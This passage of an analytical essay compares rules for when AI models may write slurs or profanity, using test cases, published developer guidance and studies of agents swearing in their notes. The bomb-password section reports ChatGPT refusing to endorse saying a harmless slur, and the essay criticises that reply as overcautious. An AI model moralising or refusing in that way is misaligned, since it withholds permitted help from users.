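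A real case from 2019 is harder. Laurie Sheck, who taught creative writing at The New School in New York, asked a class about the documentary *I Am Not Your Negro*. The film-makers took the title from a remark by James Baldwin but replaced the n-word with "Negro". Sheck said the original word while explaining this. A white student complained, and the university investigated and cleared Sheck.

A milder slur would have been useless here, because Sheck was talking about this particular word. But Sheck could have said "the n-word", and everyone would still have known what Baldwin had said. Kennedy and Volokh make a good case that teachers who quote accurately don't deserve punishment, but that doesn't mean teachers should quote a slur when a description would teach the same thing. Developers have more reason to be careful than teachers, because a teacher can see the class and prepare it, while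 a model's readers are often unknown.

### Six test cases

The differences between the rules are easiest to see when they are applied to the same requests. In the last case, the model itself must say a slur to disarm a bomb.

| Case | Total ban | Mention-only | Necessity | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks what "Boche" means | Explains it without the word | Explains it, repeating the word freely | Explains it, usually without the word | Explains it |
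| A court interpreter needs a witness's slur in English | Masks or describes it | Gives the word | Gives the word | Gives the word |
| A novelist wants dialogue for a sergeant in 1916 | Masks the slurs | Writes them as often as asked | Writes them where the scene needs them | Usually writes them |
| A user wants a page of slurs in quotation marks and gives no reason | Declines | Writes the page | Declines or masks them | Probably declines |
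| A muggle-born user asks the model to say "Morning, fellow mudblood!" | Declines | Declines | Declines | May agree |
| Only a spoken slur will disarm a bomb | Stays silent | Unclear | Speaks | Speaks |

The pupil's question is the easiest because the pupil has already supplied the word, so all four rules allow a good explanation. If the pupil asked instead what French soldiers called the Germans, a total ban would prevent a direct answer.

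The interpreter is only repeating what the witness said, so the mention-only rule allows the slur if the developer counts translating as a kind of quoting. Otherwise, the developer would have to add an exception for translation.

The novelist who gives the word to a character is also mentioning it. A sergeant who never says "Boche" might sound false, but the book's narrator could write "German". A model following the necessity rule could make that distinction. But it would have to trust that the user was writing a novel, because someone who wanted abuse could ask for it as dialogue.

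The page of slurs is the best argument against the mention-only rule. The rule would allow it because every word would be in quotation marks and nobody would be insulted, but the user could then post it under a stranger's photograph. A moderator building a filter might have a good reason to want such a list, and the necessity rule would allow it once the moderator explained. A dishonest user could give the same explanation, which is a real weakness, although such lists are easy to find without a model.

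With reclaimed slurs, it matters whose words the model is writing. If the muggle-born user asks for help spell-checking a post that greets fellow mudbloods, the greeting is the user's, and replacing the slur would change what the user wants to say. If the model greets the user that way, the words are the model's own, and it doesn't belong to the group. When members of a group reserve a word for each other, one member may not be able to give an outsider permission on behalf of the rest. The user loses little if the model declines to use the greeting, but refusing to correct the post would deny a member of the targeted group ordinary help.

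For slurs, the necessity rule gives the best results overall, but developers should say what counts as necessary. A short list would cover most cases. The model may write a slur when the word itself is the answer, when it is translating or transcribing someone's words, when it is editing the user's own text, when a character in a story would plainly say it, or when leaving it out would make an explanation unclear. Using the list would take less judgement than deciding every case individually, and people could check whether a model had followed it, though unusual cases would still need judgement.

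### The slur and the bomb

In February 2023, screenshots circulated of a puzzle that a user had given ChatGPT. In the puzzle, a nuclear bomb is about to destroy a city, the password that disarms it is a racial slur, and nobody will hear the person who says it. ChatGPT replied that saying the slur would still be wrong. One conversation with an early version of ChatGPT is weak evidence about models in general, since ChatGPT might have replied differently on another attempt, but the puzzle is a good test of rules against saying offensive words.

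Almost any account of why slurs are wrong would allow saying the password, and only a prohibition with no exceptions leads to ChatGPT's answer. Nobody hears the password, so it hurts nobody, and the speaker isn't referring to anyone or endorsing contempt. DiFranco and Morgan discuss a harder case, in which an undercover agent uses slurs to stay hidden inside a white supremacist group. They think the agent still does something wrong by voicing support for the group's contempt, and may rightly regret it, but that the value of destroying the group outweighs the wrong. If saving lives can justify the agent's slurs, it can certainly justify saying the password.

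ChatGPT's reply was a mistake even under a total ban on models writing slurs. The user asked whether a person may say a slur, and a model can answer "yes" without writing one. The reply treated a rule about the model's output as a moral rule for everyone. Refusal training could cause this mistake if it trained a model to express disapproval whenever a request mentioned slurs, but one reply isn't enough evidence to tell whether this happened.

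In the version in the table, the model controls a loudspeaker and must say the password itself. It is unclear whether the mention-only rule allows this, because a password neither refers to a group nor comments on a word. OpenAI's 2025 rules could also give a bad result if read literally. The ban on slurs and the instruction to try to prevent imminent harm both have "root" authority, the highest level, and when two root principles conflict the model should default to inaction. A sensible reader would say that a password isn't hateful content, so the two don't conflict.

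Real chatbots will almost never face this choice. A user who says that lives depend on the model typing a slur is nearly always testing or trying to trick it. The model can say that disarming the bomb is right and leave the user to say the password.

### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's written rules come closest to the necessity rule. The 2025 version allowed hateful material in critical or educational contexts, but one example shows that quoting it wasn't enough. A user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply quotes a line, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. The disapproved reply quotes the same line and adds only that it was once a common slogan. Both replies mention the line, so a mention-only rule would have allowed both.

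It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2025 exception for translating user-supplied text covered slurs. The exception applied only to "restricted or sensitive" content and didn't override any other policy. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, restricted content in an earlier version included dangerous information and personal data, and sensitive content included erotica and gore. Hateful content had its own rule. On a strict reading, then, the exception didn't cover a slur in a soldier's letter, and a model would have had to justify translating it as educational or analytical. That justification fits a historian's request, but less obviously a request from someone who wants to know what an abusive neighbour has written. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the exception includes slurs.

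OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is organised around five values, which include minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same basic hierarchy of rules. The change most relevant to swearing is to the style rules. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of the detailed ones so that style would depend more on what users prefer, and added a principle about social norms. Users could already permit swearing under the old version by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

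Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, lets users ask for crude language or profanity, but doesn't try to list the right answers to most other questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) says that no document could anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations, and that the company wants Claude to apply good judgement "contextually". Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

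The two approaches may produce the same reply to the pupil and the interpreter, but they differ more in how a user can challenge a mistake. If a model following OpenAI's rules refuses to quote a slur for a historian, the historian can point to the rule it broke. If the model relies on judgement, the historian can only argue that it judged badly.

Some businesses want stricter limits on swearing than either company sets. *SweEval* (2025), a test for models in workplaces, tells a model to include particular swear words while completing a task, in both formal and informal settings. It calls such instructions inappropriate and measures whether models resist them. A model that swears when a user asks would follow OpenAI's guidance but fail this test. Both standards are reasonable in some settings, since a bank might not want its assistant to swear at customers even if they ask. This is a good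 reason to let the business that deploys a model set the rule for profanity, but not to treat profanity like slurs.

### Models that swear when stuck

How models handle profanity has changed quickly. In 2025, before running the experiment in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, megasilverfist noticed that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 wouldn't swear unless told to directly. Asking them to imitate a sailor wasn't enough, although OpenAI's pirate example suggests it should have been.

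A year later, some users had the opposite complaint. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that ChatGPT had used a strong swear word about a character in an animated series, though the journalist had said nothing stronger than "God damn" earlier in the conversation. The journalist's colleagues and people in two online discussions had noticed the same thing. These anecdotes can't show how common the swearing was. Whether ChatGPT broke any rule is also debatable, because under OpenAI's 2025 guidance a user's manner could implicitly lift the default against swearing, and "God damn" might count as a hint. But ChatGPT swore more strongly than the user had, and a model that matches the user's level of swearing would surprise users less often.

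The best figures come from *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. It studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, often writing notes to themselves that the user never sees. Vals AI searched the notes and messages from 200,353 attempts at tasks by 102 models. Only 14 of the models swore. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its attempts, usually with "wtf". On one set of tasks, rebuilding a program without seeing its code, it swore in 133 of 198 attempts.

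All 14 came out on or after 16 July 2026. Vals AI found no swearing in the 44 older models, but 23 of those had produced too little text to support a conclusion. Comparing two versions of the same model gives stronger evidence. On one set of difficult computing tasks, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 attempts, while V2.5 Pro, released in April, swore in none of 198. Connor Frank, who wrote the study, told the press that he doesn't fully understand the cause. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), his working theory is that developers now train models on harder tasks, where the models reach more dead ends and repeat the language of frustrated people from their pre-training text.

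How often a model swears can also change when developers train it for another purpose. The company Fireworks trained a version of Kimi K3 to reason in fewer tokens. This version, Ember-1, swore in 1.8% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for the original.

The models mostly swore when a task was going badly. Excluding Inkling 2 Small, the Thinking Machines model that prompted the research, models wrote the strongest swear word in 33 attempts that Vals AI could grade. They failed 29 of these attempts, and they kept the word out of their messages in all 33.

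TechSpot reports that attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Swearing would still be a poor warning sign of failure. In its earlier report on one model, *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Vals AI found that 46 of 48 graded attempts with the strongest swear word failed. However, about three quarters of all the model's graded attempts failed, and 96% of those failures didn't contain the word. Long, difficult tasks probably cause both the swearing and the failures. TechSpot adds that swearing seems to help people persevere but shows no sign of helping models. These figures can't show whether swearing helps models, because nobody has compared the same attempts with and without it.

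In one attempt, while failing to match the colour of a pixel, Inkling 2 Small wrote the swear word it used most 787 times in its notes with an asterisk in place of a letter, and five times in full. Vals AI excluded the masked forms, so it counted five swear words. The notes had no reader who might be offended, and the model may have copied a spelling that is common online. A masked word is therefore weak evidence that the model has judged the word too offensive to write.

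### Does a word in private notes count?

The models in these studies wrote the swear words, and each one would violate a total ban that covered notes. They also used the words, as a person does when swearing alone, but they didn't say them to anyone. If the purpose of a rule is to spare readers, writing words that nobody reads doesn't defeat that purpose.

But notes don't always stay private. Vals AI published dozens of lines from them, and an agent may copy its notes into a file that a customer opens later. Anything likely to reach a reader should follow the same rule as a reply.

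A rule against slurs has purposes beyond sparing readers. DiFranco and Morgan count silent inner speech among the ways to slur people, so on their view a lack of readers is no excuse. They don't excuse a speaker who feels no contempt either, since someone who pledges loyalty to a racist group just to make business contacts still endorses its views. They do require an intentional act, and whether a language model performs any is disputed. The swearing that Vals AI quotes avoids this problem because the models were cursing failed tests and their own mistakes, which wronged nobody.

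Developers also have good reasons to let notes contain words that replies shouldn't. A model translating the soldier's letter may need to write down three English slurs and compare their force before choosing one or deciding to describe the word instead, so a ban on writing them could make the translation worse. OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning hidden partly because it may include content that would break the rules in a reply, such as a discussion of possible answers. Developers who trained models to keep their notes polite might also learn less from the notes about how a task went wrong.

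The necessity rule can therefore be looser in notes, where a model may mention any word that helps it think, but this looseness should not extend to contempt. A note reading "the user wrote 'Boche', a slur for Germans" is harmless. A note reading "the user is a Boche, so he is probably lying" would be a serious fault even if the reply were polite, because the model would be judging the user's honesty by nationality. It would still be a fault if the note said "German" instead.
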